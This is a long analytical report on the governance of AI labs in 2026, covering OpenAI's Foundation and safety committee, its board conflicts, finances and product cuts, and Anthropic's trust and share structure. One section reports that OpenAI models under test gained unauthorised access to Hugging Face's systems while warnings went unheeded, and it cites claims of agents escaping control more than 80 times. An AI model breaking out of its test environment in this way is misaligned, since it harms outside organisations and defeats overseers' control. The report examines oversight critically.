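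Six of the ten directors also have business ties to OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Campaigners make a similar complaint in their *OpenAI Report Card*, citing a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in Cerebras.

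In July 2026 two more directors with such ties joined both boards. David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, and OpenAI features both banks as customers on its website. A customer's interests differ from an investor's. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models might want them to be dependable and object to a dangerous release, but it might also want the newest model early and dislike a long halt. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent.

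On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would observe the PBC's board without a vote. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. In that role, he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

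His appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* campaigners call this the bare minimum, and two of 11 directors is a small minority. His expertise matters more than his vote on the full board, because he can probably recognise the technical dangers that Weiss expects outside directors to miss. But he, too, is part-time and needs people inside the company to tell him what is going on.

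Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the PBC. It found several hires for grantmaking and general operations, but no chief executive. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, when it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year and build up its capacity as a funder, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

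The Foundation could obtain oversight staff without new powers. Under the memorandum, the PBC must supply the staff, technology and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. There is no public evidence that the Foundation has asked for oversight staff.

### What the committee knew in summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced the two bank executives' appointments, it disclosed a serious security failure. Models it was testing had gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident tested the Safety and Security Committee's oversight of development, because OpenAI had not yet released the models.

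OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Not For Private Gain reports that one team noticed something unusual in May without understanding its significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company patched a related fault in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own models were responsible.

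The SSC's first known involvement came on 21 July, when OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether it had any part in the decisions to continue testing. The committee may have been unable to use its powers because nobody told it about the failures, or it may have known and shown poor judgement in letting the tests go on. These problems would need quite different remedies, so which one occurred is probably the most important thing that outsiders do not know about the committee.

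Part-time directors could not reasonably be expected to review every server fault, but they could have required staff to report any suspected escape from a test environment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether such a rule existed. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so weak containment is not unique to OpenAI.

California's attorney general, Bonta, reacted quickly, serving a subpoena in September and suing both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape, that it has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public material. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court,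 but they suggest that its regular meetings with his office did not give him the information he wanted.

Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any company, and did not rely on the Foundation's special duties as a charity. In suing, the state also acted against its own financial interest. The Los Angeles Times reported that investors put $366 billion of AI-related venture capital into California in 2026, about half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

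OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

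### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed listing

OpenAI has also slowed its own work. On 18 August it announced tighter security for its Astra models and kept many of their training and testing jobs on hold until they met the new standard. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk, which requires stronger safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports another pause in training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. Models now need one review before they move from research to staff use and another before public release.

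Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI must have lost money and time against competitors through these delays, which followed a public failure. They are the best evidence against Bonta's charge that the company puts growth before safety. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that managers made it. The episode therefore shows that OpenAI's executives can refuse a release, but it is weaker evidence that the Foundation can make them refuse one.

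OpenAI's written policy lagged behind these decisions. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is safe to release. The framework dated from April 2025, and OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. It did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release or specify safeguards for models at the critical level, which Astra had just reached. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

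In November OpenAI brought in four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for disclosing conflicts, resolving disputes and publishing results. The assessors could tell directors things that managers miss, if their findings reach the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

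OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing. It had filed confidentially by June 2026, days before a coalition of state attorneys general began another investigation into user safety (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The delay gives the Foundation time to settle how its control will work after the listing. A listing would bring in shareholders who never negotiated over the Foundation's powers, and would make it easier for small investors to sue over how directors balance profit and mission. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the listing.

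### Information for the public and for directors

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to define "safety and security", explain when the SSC had used its powers and what staff it had, and disclose whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The Foundation's tax filing lists its wealth and its grants (about $41 million in 2025), but those figures contain no information about oversight.

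A public report would not help directors who are themselves poorly informed. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk controls work. They report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, so that executives do not decide what the directors hear. Large banks already have internal auditors, so Vélez and Vince should know how they work.

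At OpenAI, an auditor could have checked in June whether responders were right to let the evaluation continue and taken the question to directors without a manager's permission. The auditor would have had to know about the incident, so staff would need clear rules on what to report.

The memorandum calls for an audit and risk committee at the PBC, whose directors must balance profit and mission on most questions. An auditor of safety controls would do better to report to the SSC, whose members may consider only the mission. The Foundation could ask the PBC to provide the staff.

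Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last condition is hard to meet at a frontier lab, where few people understand the systems well enough to audit them and most of those people could earn more by building models. Capture is also a risk at OpenAI because the PBC, which Altman runs, would employ the auditors, so the SSC would need to control their appointment, pay and dismissal.

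## OpenAI's products, computing deals and choice of partners

OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore profit in safety decisions, but they may weigh it when they approve a product, a computing contract or a partner. Between 2024 and late 2026 the company took on so many of each that it is reasonable to ask whether it turned any down. The answer depends on which offers it refused, which products it dropped, who made those choices, and whether the board reviewed the largest commitments. The reasons also matter, because a company that drops a weak product for a more lucrative one is being selective without giving up anything for its mission.

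### The expansion of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 Altman said he liked having "a simple business model" in which users paid for ChatGPT and were not the product, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*. He said a chatbot that told people what to buy would be dystopian.

OpenAI's business soon became more complex. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, lists two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, a project with the designer Jony Ive, medical research and advertising among OpenAI's ventures of the previous year. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* also lists shopping, a health service, a robotics programme, a jobs platform and an "adult mode". OpenAI also sold business subscriptions, a coding tool called Codex and developer access to its models, and it signed a contract with the Pentagon.

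Altman was just as ambitious about computing power, which he saw as the main limit on growth. His deals in 2025 committed OpenAI to about $600 billion of future spending, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint as *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*. By December 2026 the total was about $750 billion, due by the end of the decade.

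OpenAI signed with many suppliers partly to depend less on Microsoft's servers. TelecomLive's *OpenAI’s four-page memo to employees has a ‘brutal’ line about Microsoft* reports that the revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote to staff in April 2026 that the partnership had been foundational but had also "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". By Emerson's rule, each supplier has less power over a lab that can also buy from others, as OpenAI can from Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. But to reduce its dependence on Microsoft, OpenAI promised much more money to its suppliers overall.

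### How a supplier can invest in its own customer

In September 2025 OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia announced a deal under which Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI. A month later OpenAI gained the chance to acquire a 10% stake in Nvidia's competitor AMD (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI, The 'Bailout,' and The Likely Path Forward*).

To illustrate a deal like Nvidia's with invented figures, suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all the money on the chip maker's products, which cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back and can report $10 billion in sales, so it has in effect paid $3 billion for the shares. The lab gets its chips without spending its own revenue, but its existing owners hold a smaller percentage of the company.

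The shares cost the chip maker so little that it can accept a price an ordinary investor would think too high, which makes the lab's valuation weaker evidence of its prospects. The lab's directors also lose some freedom, because if they decide the lab has enough chips, they give up the investment as well as the order. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and the value of its shares.

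AMD, by contrast, offered shares to its customer, OpenAI. The shares are in effect a discount, which becomes more valuable if OpenAI's orders push up AMD's share price.

OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026 raised the same issue on a larger scale. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, flagged it as a risk that a substantial part of the money was due to come from Amazon and Nvidia, both key suppliers. Some of the money also depended on further agreements with partners, as Mint reports, so OpenAI's directors could not treat all of it as cash to spend freely.

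### Losses and fixed bills

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) put the year's net loss at about $38.5 billion, and the Financial Times verified the documents. This figure, which critics often cite, is a poor measure of how the business was doing because it includes a charge of roughly $30 billion that took no cash and should not recur. Before the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's investors held rights that could convert into shares, and American accounting rules treated those rights as a debt. The debt grew as the company's value rose, and that increase was recorded as the charge (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*).

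The operating loss, which leaves that charge out, is more informative. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, gives the main figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Cost of revenue, mostly running the models | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
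| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

OpenAI also has a lower figure of $8 billion, which excludes restructuring charges and all other non-cash costs. This probably makes its finances look better than they are, since non-cash costs usually include shares given to staff.

Microsoft received $10.59 billion of OpenAI's 2025 research spending, equal to about 81% of OpenAI's revenue that year. OpenAI could hardly have resisted Microsoft by threatening to move its spending elsewhere at short notice.

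OpenAI's losses grew in 2026. The company was on course to use up $45 billion of cash, about 80% more than it had forecast in February, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish summary of the American reporting. The company expected revenue of about $35 billion. It was also trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had found $11 billion so far.

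If the $750 billion of computing bills fell evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, OpenAI would owe about $188 billion a year. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion in November 2026. The bills will probably start lower and rise, and OpenAI might renegotiate some or resell capacity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that it also had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Revenue must still grow several times over to cover the contracts OpenAI has already signed. The company already spends more than it earns, so it has no surplus to absorb the loss of a large customer.

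### What OpenAI delayed, closed or scaled back

OpenAI did drop things, and more often than its reputation suggests.

| Date | What changed | Reason given | Who is known to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Delayed advertising, health and shopping agents, and Pulse, a personal assistant | Competition, above all from Google's Gemini | Altman |
| February 2026 | Told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030, after Altman had aimed for $1.4 trillion | Clearer spending targets | Not public |
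| March 2026 | Closed the Sora video app, ruled out video in ChatGPT, stopped handling purchases | Focus on coding and business customers | Fidji Simo, Altman and Mark Chen |
| April 2026 | Paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project in north-east England | Regulation and energy costs | Not public |
| August 2026 | Moved from building data centres towards leasing cloud capacity | Not public | Not public |
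| December 2026 | Stopped treating user numbers as the main measure of success | Preparing for a stock market listing | Greg Brockman |

The delays of December 2025 came during what Altman called a "code red". According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză*, a new version of Gemini had beaten OpenAI's models on industry benchmarks, and Altman temporarily reassigned staff to improve ChatGPT's speed and reliability. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said the alert would force the company to "focus", Fortune (2025) reported.

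In March 2026 the threat came from Anthropic, whose coding tools had won over business customers. Futurism's *Code Crimson* quotes Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, telling staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests". Altman and Chen, the head of research, reviewed which projects to scale back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. OpenAI closed Sora six months after launching it.

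OpenAI made these cuts but did not stick to all of them. It was testing advertisements in ChatGPT by March, about three months after Altman postponed them, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). In early April, weeks after the "side quests" speech, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying the talk show TBPN. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) covered the purchase and a planned venture, valued at $10 billion, with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. The venture fits a focus on business customers, but the talk show is harder to reconcile with it.

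The computing target moved back up too. OpenAI told investors in February that its total computing spending by 2030 would be roughly $600 billion, according to Financial Express' *‘ChatGPT must be a productivity tool,’ OpenAI CEO tells staff*, and by December it had signed for about $750 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the trend is not towards restraint. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes a change from building to leasing, which leaves construction costs with someone else but still requires OpenAI to pay rent.

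Stargate UK is the closest thing to a declined deal in the public record. OpenAI joined a large British investment package but then postponed the project over cost. The Slop quoted the company as saying it would go ahead when regulation and energy prices allowed.

### Brockman's memo of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that revenue would replace weekly users as the company's most important measure. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the memo, and Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quotes at length from a copy that CNBC saw.

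Brockman chose "time-discounted revenue" as the measure. It counts all the revenue a project should bring in, but counts later money for less. If a project brings in R(t) in year t and the yearly discount rate is r, its value today is

V = Σ R(t) / (1 + r)^t.

At a discount rate of 25%, a project that earns $100 million after six months is worth about $89 million today, while one that earns $200 million after two years is worth $128 million. The quicker project is worth more only if the rate is above about 59%. The formula can favour quick or slow projects depending on the rate, which OpenAI has not made public. Brockman's other advice leaned towards quick projects. He told staff that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for about six months.

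He made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for keeping OpenAI's general reasoning models at the frontier. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI expects those models to be the main basis of its revenue over the next two years, so the largest exception also meets the revenue test.

Brockman wrote, for example, that if the same spending would bring more users in one region and more expected revenue in another, OpenAI should choose the revenue. He also wrote that the company would sometimes build for customers who can pay "before we can bring it to everyone". OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and the old measure counted a user in a poor country as much as a user in a rich one. Brockman's answer was that revenue pays for the research and computing that make AI cheaper for everyone, and OpenAI is keeping ChatGPT's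 free version. He may be right, but the same argument could be used to justify almost any commercial decision.

He also told staff to resist the pressures of being a public company that "get in the way of the mission". An employee who has to estimate a project's revenue before starting it can easily tell whether the estimate is too low, but will find it much harder to tell when a pressure has begun to harm the mission or to know whom to ask.

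The timing suggests that Brockman was already responding to pressure. On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target. The Journal attributed this largely to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its own listing. OpenAI replied that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly.

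### What the board reviewed

Directors were apparently slow to scrutinise the computing deals. The board and Friar both supported Altman's "buy everything" strategy when he was signing the deals in 2025, Mint reports. ChatGPT's growth slowed towards the end of that year, and the company missed its goal of a billion weekly users. By April 2026 directors were examining the data-centre contracts more closely and questioning why Altman wanted more capacity. Friar had told other executives that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Altman and Friar jointly called any suggestion that they were divided or pulling back on computing "ridiculous".

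The account rests on unnamed sources and includes no deal that the board blocked. The commitments rose by about $150 billion between April and December. Directors may have slowed the increase, improved the terms or encouraged the move towards leasing, but there is no public evidence either way.

It is also doubtful that directors got a full picture from Friar, the person best placed to warn them. Outlook Business reported that Altman left her out of several discussions about infrastructure and capital, and she stopped reporting to him in August 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*. Both reports draw on The Information, a technology news site. Friar still told directors that OpenAI's internal controls were not ready for a public listing in 2026. The company later postponed the listing, though Altman gave safety as the reason.

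Some directors also had money at stake, as Altman and D'Angelo did in the Cerebras contract. Because the two boards overlap heavily, a second review by the Foundation would have involved mostly the same people.

Executives made the product decisions, which is normal, since boards rarely choose which apps to close. But several of those executives have left, so fewer people now decide what OpenAI should turn down. Simo left in July for health reasons and stayed on as an adviser. Other senior managers left in August, when Brockman was already involved in much more of the business. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one insider described him as a founder in "founder mode", and another called the departures an overdue clearing out of weak leaders.

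### Drift or a deliberate strategy

There are good arguments that the sprawl of 2025 was not mission drift. Evans interprets the many products as experiments by a company that did not know what its lasting advantage would be, because competitors could offer models about as good. According to The Decoder, Dresser defended breadth in her April memo, arguing that Anthropic's concentration on coding could become a liability as AI spread to every kind of work. Semafor's *Why OpenAI's slowdown isn't as bad as it looks* compares OpenAI with the young Google and Amazon, whose investors also had to wait before it was clear how the companies would make money. The article puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $21 billion, far above the audited $13 billion. Its argument does not depend on that figure, but it does depend on users mattering more than sales, a priority that Brockman's memo reversed eight months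 later.

The accounts also offer some support. More than half of OpenAI's 2025 spending went on research and development, which is consistent with a scientific mission. But spending on sales and marketing grew fivefold in a year, while research spending grew about two and a half times. The research budget also pays for commercial models as well as any work that serves only the mission.

There was also a case for buying computing power early. In spring 2026 Anthropic and other companies ran short of capacity, and their customers faced outages and rationing. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's caution now looked like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that some companies had pulled "the risk dial too far". By the third quarter, OpenAI's extra capacity had still not brought in enough customers to pay for it. Anthropic had about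 $17 billion in revenue to OpenAI's $10 billion and was losing far less money.

Advertising is the clearest case of a change of mind under financial pressure. In June 2025 Altman said that any way of making money that altered ChatGPT's answers would be a "trust-destroying moment". OpenAI now runs advertisements beside conversations in the free and cheaper versions. This is consistent with what Altman said as long as the answers stay independent of the advertisers, but it abandons the simple model he had praised. Friar said in December that advertising had reached $3 billion a year. She admitted that the estimate was based on sales on Cyber Monday alone, when American shops advertise heavily, and said she did not want to oversell it, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*, a Taiwanese report. Even at that rate, advertising is only about 6% of annualised revenue, so OpenAI has so far earned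 a modest return from a business its chief executive had disliked.

The Information reported that growth targets had reached the research team, which is more worrying if true. Staff reportedly prioritised measures of user engagement during post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour. The Decoder connects this with ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with several suggested follow-up questions. That would be mission drift in the strict sense, because commercial aims would be shaping the model itself. Making revenue the main target could reduce the pressure to increase engagement, since business subscribers do not need to chat for longer, but advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want longer chats.

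OpenAI's computing contracts are stronger evidence of drift than its many products, because they are harder to abandon. It could close Sora within six months of launching it, but it cannot easily leave a contract that runs to 2030. OpenAI made the commitments first, then missed its targets, and then required staff to weigh revenue before starting a project. Each decision could have seemed to serve the mission at the time.

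OpenAI therefore turns down some deals, or at least drops some products. But it has given commercial reasons for dropping products and projects: a competitor had pulled ahead, energy cost too much, or business customers were worth more. Its public refusals on safety grounds concern models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, and the listing. OpenAI has never announced that it turned away an investor, a supplier or a large customer because the deal conflicted with its mission.

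### The deals that nobody announces

That silence is weak evidence that no such refusal happened. A company that turns down an investor may want its money later, and the investor does not want to publicize the rejection. Confidentiality agreements usually cover failed negotiations.

A company's requests to the government sometimes become public. Friar suggested at a conference in November 2025 that the federal government might guarantee OpenAI's loans. Kantrowitz recounts that Friar soon withdrew the remark and that the White House ruled out a bailout.

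Once it becomes public, OpenAI's prospectus should show how much of the $750 billion the company must pay even if it leaves the capacity idle, because companies that list in the United States have to describe their main contracts and the risks they carry. The rules do not require a company to disclose the offers its directors declined, so investors would not learn about those.

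## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and stock market listing

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November, while OpenAI has yet to publish one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust). The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. Anthropic's founders gave the Trust a narrower job than the OpenAI Foundation has, and before the listing they gave themselves a majority of the ordinary votes. Anthropic's ability to refuse a deal or hold back a model may therefore depend on whether the trustees or the founders prevail when they disagree.

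### The 2023 design

Anthropic justified the Trust in 2023 by pointing out that the directors of a public benefit corporation still answer only to its shareholders. Anthropic wanted some directors to answer to people who did not stand to profit. It gave five trustees Class T shares, which have almost no financial value but let the trustees elect and remove part of the board.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped draft the arrangement for Anthropic, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would start by choosing one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years.

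Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, but it can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid an unreasonable expense. The trust agreement lets the company, and shareholders with a large enough stake, go to court to enforce the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues mention no one who could enforce it on the public's behalf, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware can for OpenAI's nonprofit.

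The Trust has no direct power over products, contracts or staff. A spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that trustees could not dismiss the chief executive, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to elect directors willing to make the change. Anthropic wanted trustees to concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure executives had reason to evaluate future models for catastrophic dangers instead of racing to release them. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

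### How the Trust filled its seats

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who ran global health and development charities; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity linked to the effective altruism movement; and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny and Christiano knew the most about AI safety, and both left within about a year, Matheny because of a possible conflict of interest and Christiano to take a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, reported that the Trust had replaced neither by the end of May 2024 and criticized Anthropic for not announcing the departures.

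Later trustees have mostly come from government, law and academia. They include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who joined in January 2026; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined later. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October 2026, five days before the public filing, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Shah still chairs the Trust. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

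That may matter less than it seems, because a trustee's main job is to choose directors, and few people have more experience than Bernanke with institutions in a crisis. Anthropic quotes him as saying that AI's effects will depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". But trustees who cannot judge a technical warning will struggle to tell whether their directors are ignoring one.

The Trust was also slow to fill board seats. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Shah said that Hastings's leadership experience and philanthropy made him "uniquely qualified", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Chris Liddell, a former White House official, then joined the board. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic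 announced that Trust-appointed directors now held four of the seven seats, a majority.

The Trust could probably have had its majority sooner. Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, it would gain its last seat in May 2027 or eight months after the directors determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year alone. If the directors determined this promptly, the Trust's right to a majority began in early 2025. But the certificate set no deadline for using that right, and directors without conflicts of interest are hard to find because so many companies in the industry are Anthropic's customers, suppliers or competitors.

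The Trust's majority lasted until May 2026, when Kreps resigned. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors chose. The seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so for at least four months before the filing Dario Amodei had the deciding vote on a board that the Trust was supposed to control.

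### The five share classes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the formal name for its prospectus, divides the company's common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and earlier investors | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
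| T | The Trust | No | Election and removal of most directors |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | No | 50.1% of general votes, including on the remaining directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few special matters |

Class N shares generally convert to Class A when a holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic will give 5% of its shares, as non-voting Class N shares, to a charitable Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

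Anthropic added the founders' share late in the drafting. The first of the seven drafts it released had no such share and left control with the Trust, according to a deal lawyer's comparison in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Each of the seven founders in Founder LLC has one vote there, so any four of them can direct 50.1% of the company's votes (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's.

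The founders' voting power far exceeds their ownership. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion in total. At the listing price of $83 and a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, they together own roughly 9% of the company, and each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. This weakens their personal motive to put the share price first but doesn't remove it.

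Because of the share, public shareholders cannot force the founders to release a model sooner or cut spending on safety, and they cannot stop the founders from choosing to do either.

### How many seats the Trust controls

Reports have differed on whether the Trust controls four of the seven board seats, or only three and a say in choosing a fourth. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic states that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who will form a majority, which on a board of seven means at least four.

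thezvi calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, cites Harvard law professor Jesse Fried's view that a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the Trust's four appointments. The Trust can therefore count on only three of its four seats if the founders object.

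The founders' share determines who fills the other three. If the Trust and the founders came into conflict, each side would have three directors, and whichever side filled the contested seat would control the company. Trustees would need that seat to stop a dangerous release or replace Dario Amodei. Without such a conflict, the qualification hardly matters, since the founders have no obvious reason to oppose a director like Narasimhan.

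### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic has always let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 it said that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats, and it presented the override as a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. ailabwatch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found voting thresholds for such changes in the company's Delaware filings, and reports before the listing put the figure at 85%. At that level, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked such a change. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in 2024 that Amazon and Google could not force a change because they held no voting shares.

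The listing changed who can overrule the Trust. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together now can. The reports of an 85% vote described the company before it listed. Loops' October account falls between those reports and the prospectus. Loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate as amended in September, and inferred that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, must contain one.

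This is a bigger change than the difference in percentages suggests. An investor override protects investors against a mission body that goes too far. Under the new terms, outside investors cannot cancel the Trust's powers, but the founders can if the staff agree, even though the Trust exists to check the founders' decisions.

According to thezvi, an Anthropic employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most influence. These employees may care more about the mission than OpenAI's employees did in 2023, when many were waiting to sell shares. Anthropic's staff could also reverse a board's decision by voting with the founders, without having to threaten to leave, but this would be an improvement only if the board was wrong.

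The founders' power has no fixed end date, but once most of them have left, their special share and the employees' votes disappear. At that point thezvi expects the Trust to run the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some directors each year. The Trust is therefore due to be strongest after the people who designed it have gone. That suits a body meant to protect the mission from future managers, but the Trust is much less useful if the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years, while the founders are still in charge. The founders themselves expect AI to become very powerful in that period.

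### Committees and the controlled-company exemption

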